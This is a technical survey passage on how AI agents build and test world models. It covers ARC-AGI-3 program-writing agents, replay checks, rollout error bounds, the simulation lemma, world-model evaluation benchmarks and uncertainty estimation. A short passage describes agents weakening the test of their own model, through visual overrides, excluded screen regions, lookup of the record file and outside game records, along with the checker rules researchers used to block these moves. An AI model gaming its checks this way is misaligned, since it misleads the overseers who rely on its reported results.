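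$$\hat s_0 = \mathrm{init}(o_0), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat T(\hat s_t, a_t).$$

The program passes if $\mathrm{draw}(\hat s_t) = o_t$ at every step, with all 4,096 cells correct. If an action ends the level, the check compares only the outcome. Because the program continues from its own predictions, an error in a hidden value, such as the count of remaining moves, causes a mismatch as soon as it affects a frame. Here the program predicts column 11 and the record has column 10, so it fails. The agent adds a condition that a grey cell blocks the square. It also checks the new program against every earlier attempt, since a repair for one level can break another.

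The script also prompts the agent to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules. The agent then writes a planner, which searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that completes the level. A second check tests whether the planner can find such sequences for levels the agent has already solved.

Finally, the agent acts through a plan executor, which predicts the next frame, makes one move in the real game and compares the predicted frame with the actual one. At the first mismatch, the executor abandons the rest of the plan and saves both frames for the agent to examine. This limits the damage from a wrong model. If a thirty-move plan goes wrong at the fourth move, the agent has used only four actions. The agent could bypass the executor, although the prompt told it to use the executor as early as possible and to fix any mismatch before continuing.

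This system solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, scoring 58.12%, and 8 with GPT-5.4, scoring 41.29%. Rodionov discarded early runs in which agents had access to outside information, such as published game records or a second copy of the game.

### Many programs pass the same check

A mismatch proves that the program contains an error, but a program can match the result of every move the agent has made and still be wrong. After the four presses in the example, at least four programs would pass. They predict different results for a new level in which the square starts in column 4, the grey cell is in column 9 and the agent presses the right key six times.

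| Rule for the right key | Passes on the first level | Predicted column on the new level |
|---|---|---|
| Move unless a grey cell is in the way | yes | 8 |
| Move unless the square is in column 10 | yes | 10 |
| Move, but only three times per level | yes | 7 |
| Look up the next frame in the record | yes | none |

More presses against the grey cell would not show which of these rules is correct. Moving the square left and then right again would take two actions and rule out the limit of three moves. To tell whether the grey cell or column 10 stops the square, the agent needs a grey cell in another column.

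Simplification is a way of choosing between programs when the record can't. The idea has a formal version called minimum description length, which prefers the model $M$ that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of whatever else is needed to reproduce the data $D$. A program that passes the replay check already reproduces every frame from the starting frame and the actions, so the second term is essentially zero and the shortest passing program wins. That rules out the lookup program, which has to contain or read the whole record.

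The grey-cell rule and the column-10 rule each take about one line at first. Over several levels, the grey-cell rule is shorter because the column rule needs a new number whenever the obstacle moves. Rodionov therefore schedules one light prompt to simplify at first and four broader ones later. He doesn't measure program length, so the agent decides which distinctions the evidence requires.

An agent that writes its own model can also weaken the test of that model. Rodionov lets a program override visual details it can't explain, but the check reports each override as a warning. Courtis and colleagues let a program exclude an on-screen timer from the comparison. Their checker accepts only a straight strip at most two cells wide, so the agent can't exclude a large area it has failed to predict. The checker also rejects programs that refer to the file containing the record. These rules close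 obvious loopholes, but a program with the column-10 rule would still pass.

### Does the agent need the program?

Rodionov's first system combined the program, the simplification prompts, the replay check and the planner, so he couldn't tell from its score which of them helped. In July 2026 he compared four versions on the same 25 public games. One version had to describe the game only in text. A second also had to maintain a program, a third also received simplification prompts, and the fourth added the replay check. The table gives their average scores as percentages. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much the model reasons.

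| Model and effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With replay check too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

On its own, requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings where Rodionov tested it, by as much as 7.7 points. Adding simplification raised the score in three settings but lowered it in the weakest, where repeated rewriting may have damaged world models that were only partly correct. The version with the replay check scored highest in every setting, but it also received ready-made templates and tools, so the check may not be the only reason. The text-only agent could still run Python, so the experiment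 tested the value of maintaining a program rather than the value of code.

Stronger models seem to benefit less from the program, though the trend is uneven. With more reasoning, the full version's lead over the text-only one grew from 5.0 to 13.1 points with GPT-5.4, but shrank from 6.8 to 2.3 with GPT-5.5 and from 6.6 to 2.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models' scores were close to 100, however, which left little room for a lead. At the highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 public levels with text alone, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The full version used more than three times as many tokens, by Rodionov's cost-weighted count, to gain the last 2.8 points.

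Small differences in the table are unreliable because each agent played each game once. On one game, the full version with GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 4.8 while the text-only version scored 90.6. Rodionov attributes this to tunnel vision in that run, since the full version did much better on the same game at the other settings. If the full version had also scored 90.6, its average would have been 3.4 points higher, which is more than its lead over the text-only version.

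All these results come from public games, which the foundation made easier than the hidden ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also released after the games, so the games may have been in their training data. To show how little a public score can prove, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

Agents that use code more loosely have done well in the foundation's own competition. According to ARC Prize, the Duck, a prizewinning agent from Tufa Labs, wrote code but had few tools built for it, and the team found that hand-crafted tools made it worse. Tufa Labs later won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal, though not necessarily with the same agent. The winners of the paper prize let a model use code to search its complete history.

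### When the same action has different results

The agent also needs a way to choose its next action, which none of these checks provides. OPINE-World, which Courtis and colleagues built, chooses partly by counting. It writes its hypotheses in plain language and in a Python program, and it keeps a table of what has happened to each type of object after each action in each context. At first, the context is a list of the kinds of object nearby.

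Suppose the agent has pressed "right" ten times, and the player moved six times and stayed put four times. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the presses must have come from at least two kinds of situation that the table doesn't distinguish. Here, the difference is whether there was a wall to the player's right. This is perceptual aliasing in the agent's description of the game, even though the frames may differ.

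For a row of the table with $n$ observations, of which $C(e)$ had effect $e$, the system estimates the probability of that effect and the row's uncertainty as

$$\hat q(e) = \frac{1 + C(e)}{m + n}, \qquad \eta = -\frac{1}{\ln m} \sum_e \hat q(e) \ln \hat q(e),$$

where $m$ is the number of kinds of effect. The added 1 prevents the system from treating an effect as impossible just because it hasn't seen it. The uncertainty $\eta$ is 1 when all effects are equally likely and approaches 0 as one becomes certain. With only two effects, "moved" and "stayed", the example gives these values.

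| Row | Moved | Stayed | Uncertainty | With ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All presses of "right" | 6 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| No wall to the right | 6 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Wall to the right | 0 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

More presses barely change the uncertainty of the combined row, because the missing distinction is still missing. Once the system separates the cases, more data quickly reduces the uncertainty that remains. (A neural world model has no such table, so it needs other ways to estimate what it doesn't know.)

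The system passes the most uncertain of its well-tested rows to the language model, which proposes a distinction. With enough candidates, one will separate any ten outcomes by chance, much as column 10 happened to explain where the blue square stopped. The system therefore accepts a distinction only if it reduces the uncertainty by a minimum amount and produces at least one group with enough observations and a consistent result. It excludes exact positions from the general candidates because they would split off individual cases. The program still has to pass the replay check, because the table records that the player's position changed but not by how much.

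Mixed results can also have other causes. The agent may have given movable blocks and fixed walls the same type, confused two objects between frames, or missed a hidden counter. It can't distinguish these causes by the uncertainty figure alone, so it has to propose a change and test it.

The agent also sees a list of the objects and actions with few or mixed results, so it can try those next. With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.40% on the public games and completed 20 of the 25. Without the counts, it scored 20.24 points lower and completed 12. Courtis and colleagues found that in several games the agent without the counts kept repeating similar moves and never tried the interaction it needed. With the counts, the agent sometimes wasted moves investigating objects unrelated to the goal.

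The paper also compares its 78.40% with 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the same 1.5% for the model on ARC-AGI-3, where official scores come from the harder, hidden games. If the paper used that official score, the comparison exaggerates what OPINE-World added. The 20.24-point loss is better evidence because both versions played the same games.

Courtis and colleagues tested the system only in deterministic games. If a floor were slippery and each attempt to move had a 60% chance of working, the counts would look the same as for the undetected wall. The agent could then use its moves searching for a distinction that doesn't exist.

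## Checking a world model against the environment

The replay check tests a world model only on moves the agent has already made, so a wrong model can pass it. A harder test compares the model's predictions with observations that weren't used to build it. The simplest version measures one-step prediction error. The tester gives the model a real state and an action, then compares the predicted next state with the one the environment produces.

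This test is cheap, since every recorded step supplies one check. But an agent plans many steps ahead, and after the first step the model works from its own predictions instead of real states. If each step has a 1% chance of an error, independently of the others, the probability that a 100-step rollout contains no error is

$$0.99^{100} = 0.37.$$

A model that is right 99% of the time therefore goes wrong somewhere in about 63% of such rollouts.

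### How errors grow

The size of an error after 100 steps depends on what the later steps do to it. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after $k$ steps. The next step adds a new error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies the old one by at most some factor $L$. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses this to derive a limit on the error after $K$ steps:

$$e_{k+1} \le L\, e_k + \epsilon, \qquad e_K \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1}).$$

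With a one-step error of at most 1 millimetre, small differences in $L$ have a large effect.

| $L$ | Example | Largest possible error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl | 1 cm |
| 1 | A robot that moves a set distance per command | 10 cm |
| 1.05 | A ball starting to roll off a ridge | 2.6 m |

All three models would get the same score on a one-step test. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) studied simulated and real systems and found that a system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of long-range errors more than anything else they examined, including how they collected the data and trained the model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, many practical methods keep their rollouts short partly because errors grow as a rollout gets longer. Dreamer, for example, uses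 16 steps.

A model can also predict a whole sequence at once, so it never takes its own output as input. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a model of this kind on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control tasks. Policies trained with it performed 44% better than those trained with one-step models. The study attributes part of this gain to the model also being a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators.

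### The simulation lemma

Some prediction errors make no difference to the task, so accurate predictions of states may be less important than an accurate estimate of a policy's value, or expected total reward. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, gives an upper bound on the error in a model's estimate of this value.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them correctly. If $\gamma$ is the discount per step, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $e$ be the largest total variation distance between the true transition probabilities $T$ and the model's $\hat T$. This is the share of the probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. For a fixed policy, the true value $V$ and the model's value $\hat V$ satisfy

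$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s)\, V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s)\, \hat V(s').$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first and regrouping gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s)\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s' \mid s) - \hat T(s' \mid s)\big]\hat V(s').$$

The first sum is an average of the value errors at the next states, so it can't exceed the largest value error anywhere, $D$. The second sum is the effect of putting a share $e$ of the probability on the wrong states. Since the values of two states differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, this sum is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

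$$D \le \gamma D + \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the limit is 99. No value can exceed 100 anyway, so the lemma rules out almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this derivation is too pessimistic. It lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. They instead tracked how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-e)^t$, or 37% after 100 steps, and the limit becomes

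$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)} = 49.7.$$

This limit is still half of the possible value, and no general limit can be lower, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose that a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and never breaks down, so its true value is 100. The model gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good, which lowers the value to 50.3. In a one-step test, the model would always give 99% probability to what actually happens.

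The actual value error is much smaller when the predicted mistakes don't last. If the robot in the model started working again one step after each breakdown, the model's value would be 99.0. The one-step error would stay the same, but the value error would fall from 49.7 to 1.0.

Value errors are also smaller when the model's errors are mostly in states the policy rarely visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the value error as a discounted sum of the one-step errors along the policy's own path, so errors off that path don't affect it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with the average over the states the policy visits, though its constant is twice as large. If the model has a 1% error in one of every hundred visited states and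 is exact in the rest, this version limits the value error to about 2.

This average applies to only one policy. A new policy trained inside the model may reach states where the model is less accurate. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy according to the model falls short of the true best policy by at most twice the value error. In the example, that bound allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100. A tester therefore learns more from rollouts that follow the policy the agent will use and run for as long as the agent's plans than from one-step accuracy.

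### What a run of correct predictions shows

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent checks and finds no mismatch. If the model's true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, and a higher error rate would make that chance even smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

A model with an error rate just under 1% still goes wrong in most 100-step rollouts. To show with the same confidence that at least 95% of those rollouts are free of error, the tester would need about 5,800 one-step checks without a mismatch. Checking 59 complete rollouts without a mismatch would show the same thing in about as many steps, without assuming that errors at different steps are independent.

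The 1% figure also holds only for situations like those the tester checked. Checks made by day, for example, don't limit the error rate at night. Three hundred consecutive camera frames from one trip across a room are closer to a single check than to 300. If the agent repairs its model after a failure and then passes the same 300 checks, the result shows only that the repair fits those cases, so the agent needs new cases to test the repaired model.

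How accurate a model has to be depends on the decision. If a model's travel times are wrong by up to three minutes, an agent can safely use it to choose between a ten-minute route and a twenty-minute one, but not between a ten-minute route and an eleven-minute one. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) therefore tests whether a model is good enough for the decision at hand, using decisions held out of training.

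### Different histories, same state

Next-step accuracy can also mislead because many different states allow the same next steps. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random contains no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of states because only full columns are forbidden.

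"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two tests for environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The compression test checks whether the model allows exactly the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the model separates histories that lead to different states, since some continuation must be possible after one and not the other. An exact Bayes filter would pass both, because its predictions depend on the history only through its belief about the current state.

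The researchers applied these tests to transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. The training data came from taxi rides, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". It did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random changes to simulate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

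In the table, distinction precision is the share of the differences the model implies that are real, and distinction recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

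All three networks did very well by the usual measures. The first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe could recover the current intersection from each network at least 91% of the time. The third scored 50% on compression because longer continuations revealed differences. It would have scored 100% if the test had compared only the next turn.

The compression test is strict, however. It counts a continuation as possible if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The model fails on a pair of histories if even one of 30 sampled continuations is possible after the first history but not after the second. A model can therefore fail because it gives a single turn a probability of 1.1% after the first history and 0.9% after the second.

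A second experiment doesn't depend on that threshold. While a transformer was giving directions, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal turn picked at random, as if the driver had met a detour. They made sure a route to the destination still existed. The table shows the percentage of trips that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
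|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The routes in the first training set average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of trips would include a detour. Since 31% of trips failed, a single detour was probably enough to make a trip fail in most cases.

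The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each transformer's directions. Even the transformer trained on random walks produced a map with streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers to cross other streets. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct directions at the same rate as the transformer's errors, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. The transformer was therefore not just using a correct map and making random mistakes.

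The same contrast appeared in two transformers that earlier researchers had trained on the board game Othello. Both did well on the usual tests, but the one trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, while the one trained on artificially generated games scored 98%. With 10% of the moves replaced by other legal ones, the championship model produced a valid game 5% of the time and the other model 97%.

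In both experiments, the better model had trained on moves that a skilled driver or player would avoid. In the taxi experiment, the random walks were also the largest training set, about 30 times the size of the shortest-route set. But size alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because the set with simulated traffic was ten times the size of the shortest-route set, and the model trained on it handled detours no better than the one trained on shortest routes.

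### Reusing a model for a new task

A model that predicts well may still not help much with a different question about the same environment. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Isaac Newton's laws also gave the force on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

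Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to output the force on each planet. If it had already represented masses and distances, it should have needed few examples to learn Newton's law, but it predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers fitted formulas to its force predictions for five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, none of them Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

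The researchers' method, an inductive bias probe, trains a network on many small artificial tasks and examines how it fills in the cases it hasn't seen. A network that has learned the state should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, and usually different answers for two that lead to different states. On Othello, a transformer first trained to predict moves scored 0.70 on the first property and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves brought no benefit on either measure.

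The networks tended to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal moves, even when the pieces were different. This is a sensible shortcut for a network that only has to predict the next move, but it fails on new tasks such as determining which player has more pieces.

The probe measures what a network learns from further training, so a poor result doesn't make the original predictions wrong. An agent can use the orbit model if it needs only the planets' positions, but it needs to test the model separately for each other task it plans to use it for. The network's design also affects what it learns. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbital data.

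### Testing after free exploration

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldTest, a two-phase test of how well an agent learns an environment by exploring it. In the first phase, the agent explores for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and can reset the environment to its starting state at any time. It knows what type of test will follow but not the details. In the second phase, it acts in a test version of the environment and is scored only on its behaviour there, so the same test works for a person, a neural world model or an agent that writes a program.

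AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129 tasks. In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recording with some areas hidden and picks which of six patches completes the last frame. In change detection, a rule changes during play, and the agent must report the first step at which the change shows. In planning, the agent must make part of the grid match a target pattern without using resets.

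The researchers tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6. People scored 90.2%, based on the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, which was chosen to represent someone making an effort. An average participant would have scored lower. The models had one attempt at each problem.

| Model | Overall | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning |
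|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

Guessing would give about 17% on masked frames, so several of these results are not far above chance. Planning scores are even harder to interpret, because an agent can reach the target without any world model. An agent that pressed keys at random for up to 1,000 steps reached it in 39.9% of the planning tasks on average, more than any of the 2025 models, though it needed hundreds of steps.

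A perfect world model doesn't guarantee a high score on AutumnBench. The researchers built an agent that could run the true program of each environment and planned with a simple search of limited depth. It did significantly worse than people on all three tests. A low score can therefore reflect poor planning or reasoning as well as a poor model.

People reset each of the 43 environments at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of them. A reset lets an agent repeat an experiment from the same state with one change, and people seem to have used resets this way. The researchers measured how much of the action sequence before a reset reappeared in the same order after it, and found an average of 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. They caution that this doesn't prove that resets caused the higher scores.

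Limited exploration explains only part of the gap. By the end of the exploration phase, people had triggered 92.5% of the rules in the environments' programs and Claude 4 Sonnet had triggered 82.5%. Claude had observed most of what it needed but still scored far lower than people did.

The researchers also blame a failure to revise beliefs. Models often noticed that the test frames contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still used them. In a published example, Claude 4 Sonnet explored a grid with a single blue cell. It concluded that the left key moved the cell right, that the other three arrow keys moved it left, and that the cell never moved vertically. The benchmark lists this environment as one that involves chance and change without input, so the keys may have had no effect. According to its notes, the model never tried waiting without pressing a key. In the test, the cell moved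 up and down with no key pressed. The model recorded the contradiction but kept looking for a regular pattern, first gravity and then an oscillation.

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better at planning than the older models, but not at change detection. In 12 environments no model scored on any task. These results may already be out of date, because scores on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires agents to learn by interacting, have risen sharply since March 2026.

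*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tested other recent models on a related ability, predicting what software environments will return when an agent acts. Its own model averaged 58.71 on a five-part rubric and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.25, a difference too small to mean much when a developer is testing its own product. The best score in software engineering was 68.49, but the best in web search, where the content changes constantly, was 37.82. Rubric scores measure the quality of predictions, so they can't be converted into an error rate per step.

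### Changing the action

A world model has to predict what would happen if the agent acted differently. Recorded behaviour is a poor test of this because the recorded actions usually suit the situation. Suppose a driver brakes in 98 of 100 recorded approaches to a red light. A model that ignores the brake pedal and always predicts that the car will slow down is right 98% of the time. The replay check would rarely expose this fault, and an agent that planned with the model might conclude that it never needs to brake.

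The tester should start from the same state twice, change only the action, and compare both predictions with what happens. On a closed track, for example, if the tester pressed the brake on a random half of the approaches, a model that ignores the pedal would be right only half the time. The prediction also has to stay the same for an irrelevant action, such as turning on the radio.

In a game or simulator, the tester can reset the environment to the same state. If the environment involves chance, the tester has to repeat each action many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. A physical robot can never return to exactly the same state, but it can choose actions at random in similar situations and compare the results for each action, much as a medical trial compares treatments.

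The Manhattan detours are a test of this kind, since they forced turns that the transformer would not have chosen. But the transformer still had to choose the rest of the route, so the detours don't test its world model alone. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) removes that choice by giving scripted key presses to twelve video world models, including Genie 3, and testing whether the generated view moves accordingly. Six of the twelve take camera positions instead of key presses, so the testers first have to convert the script, and a wrong turn in one of those models may come from an error in the conversion.

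Some actions are too dangerous or expensive to try. A warehouse robot can't drive off a loading dock to test its model's prediction, so it has to judge how likely that prediction is to be wrong.

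## Estimating what the world model does not know

Suppose the warehouse robot has to predict how far it will roll after braking near the edge of the loading dock. Its designers have trained three networks on the same recorded stops, starting each network from different random weights. The networks predict 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 metres. Each also outputs a variance of 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 metres.

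The total variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their predictions:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic estimate}} = 0.04 + 0.027 = 0.067.$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $y$ the outcome and $\theta$ one of the networks. The 0.04 is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. The brakes grip slightly differently each time, and recording more stops would not change that. The 0.027 is the networks' disagreement, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. Recording more stops near the dock would tend to bring the three predictions closer together.

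*JUCAL* (2026) points out that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can lead to very different decisions. If the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, the robot has to leave a wider margin at the edge. If it is mostly epistemic, the robot could first practise braking on the same floor somewhere safe.

The three networks form an ensemble, which is one of four main ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. Wen and colleagues compared examples of all four, and the overhead figures in the table are from their tests on DreamerV3.

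| Estimate | What the agent computes | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one prediction | The variance or entropy of the predicted distribution | None |
| Ensemble disagreement | The differences between several networks' predictions | Three times the cost for three full models, or 52–62% more parameters for five small predictors |
| Distance from the training data | How far the current state is from recorded ones | From 4% to 240% more parameters |
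| Evidential estimate | The amount of evidence behind a prediction | 10–12% more parameters for a separate network |

### The spread of one prediction

The variance of a single prediction requires no extra computation because the network has already produced it. Entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the outcomes, requires very little. Both mainly describe aleatoric uncertainty. A network that has seen only dry floors may make the same prediction for a wet floor, 2.0 metres with a variance of 0.04, because nothing in its training made the variance rise there.

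The variance can be wrong even on familiar floors if the training loss is badly chosen. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released code of the Robotic World Model, which predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. During training, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, draws a random prediction $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, and receives the squared error of that draw as its loss. If $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

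$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

This is lowest when $\sigma = 0$, so training pushes the network to predict no randomness at all, however noisy the robot's movements are.

### Why networks can agree and be wrong

Now suppose the floor by the dock is wet, so the robot would roll 3 metres. The three networks still predict 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, because all their recordings come from dry floors. Their disagreement is 0.027, but the squared error of their average prediction is 1.

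Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain such cases by dividing a model's expected error into three parts. For squared error, these are

$$\sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

The first part is the noise in the environment. The second is the squared bias, where the bias is the gap between the true average outcome $f(x)$ and the average prediction $\bar f(x)$ over many possible training runs. The third is how much the prediction $\hat f(x)$ varies between those runs. Disagreement between networks can reveal only the third part. The bias comes from limited data and from regularisation, which steers training towards simpler functions. Networks with the same data and regularisation tend to share this bias. Disagreement doesn't fully capture even the third part, because a different set of recordings might have moved all three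 predictions together.

Bias can also inflate the aleatoric estimate. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a curve that changed rapidly in one region, where the data had almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the changes, so they disagreed little there, and their predicted variances rose to account for the errors. An agent using these figures would wrongly conclude that the region was random and that more data would not help.

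Disagreement can also depend on the spread of the networks' random starting weights, which has nothing to do with the environment. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) demonstrates this for linear models. In a small version of its argument, each network predicts the rolling distance as $w_1 \times \text{speed} + w_2 \times \text{slope}$, and every recorded stop was on level ground. Training gives all the networks the same $w_1$, but it never changes $w_2$ because the slope was always zero, so each network keeps its random starting value. With the same recordings, the networks' predictions for a 5-degree ramp have a standard deviation of 0.05 metres if the designers drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 5 metres if they used a standard deviation of 1.

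The disagreement in this example grows with the slope, so it correctly identifies steeper ramps as less familiar, but its size is arbitrary. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defends ensembles on empirical grounds, finding that they capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, which appears to be the larger part. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for networks that process graphs. The networks in an ensemble had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they still agreed in unfamiliar conditions where their errors grew. A designer therefore has to test an ensemble on the kind of network and data that the agent will use.

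### When an imagined rollout returns to familiar ground

Rollouts cause a further problem in models like Dreamer. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent state-space models on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state, then ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. To measure the true error, they ran the same actions in the simulator and compared body positions.

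From unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of the familiar ones, even though the error kept growing. The researchers suggest that the latent state drifts towards regions that were common in training, where the networks agree. For instance, if a rollout starts with the figure tripping, the model may soon predict that it is running normally again. Because running earns reward in these tasks, the imagined rollouts also overestimated the reward.

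By contrast, models that predict joint angles and speeds directly tend to make unstable predictions in unfamiliar states, and their disagreement rises with the error. The evidence for drift in the latent states is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. It comes from two-dimensional plots of those states, and Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation.

### Distance and evidence

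An agent can also measure how far its current state is from those in its recordings, using the features that its network has learned. It can use, for example, the distance to the nearest recorded states or the Mahalanobis distance to their average. A change that the features don't capture won't affect the distance. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean a large error, because some unfamiliar situations are easy to predict. Wen and colleagues point out that such measures depend on the state but not the action. Suppose a robot has driven over wet floors but braked only on dry ones. When it first brakes on a wet floor, the distance is small because the robot has seen wet floors before.

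Evidential methods train one network to output both a prediction and the amount of evidence behind it. For example, 6 successes in 8 attempts and 600 in 800 both suggest a 75% chance of success, but the second result is based on a hundred times as much evidence. Training the network to estimate the amount of evidence is difficult because researchers can use recorded outcomes to check the 75% prediction, but not to check whether the network should have assigned it the evidence of 8 attempts or 800.

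Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, found that these methods' measures of epistemic uncertainty can rank situations, but the size of the measures has no fixed meaning. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, add that the estimated epistemic uncertainty can persist even with infinite data. They think these methods are better understood as detectors of inputs unlike the training data.

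### The Lucid World Model

The Lucid World Model (Wen et al., September 2026) is an evidential method for world models with discrete latent states. DreamerV3's latent state includes 32 discrete variables, each like a many-sided die. For each die, a network predicts the probability of each face, and the model mixes in 1% of a uniform distribution so that no face has zero probability. The Lucid World Model replaces this fixed 1% with a share that depends on evidence.

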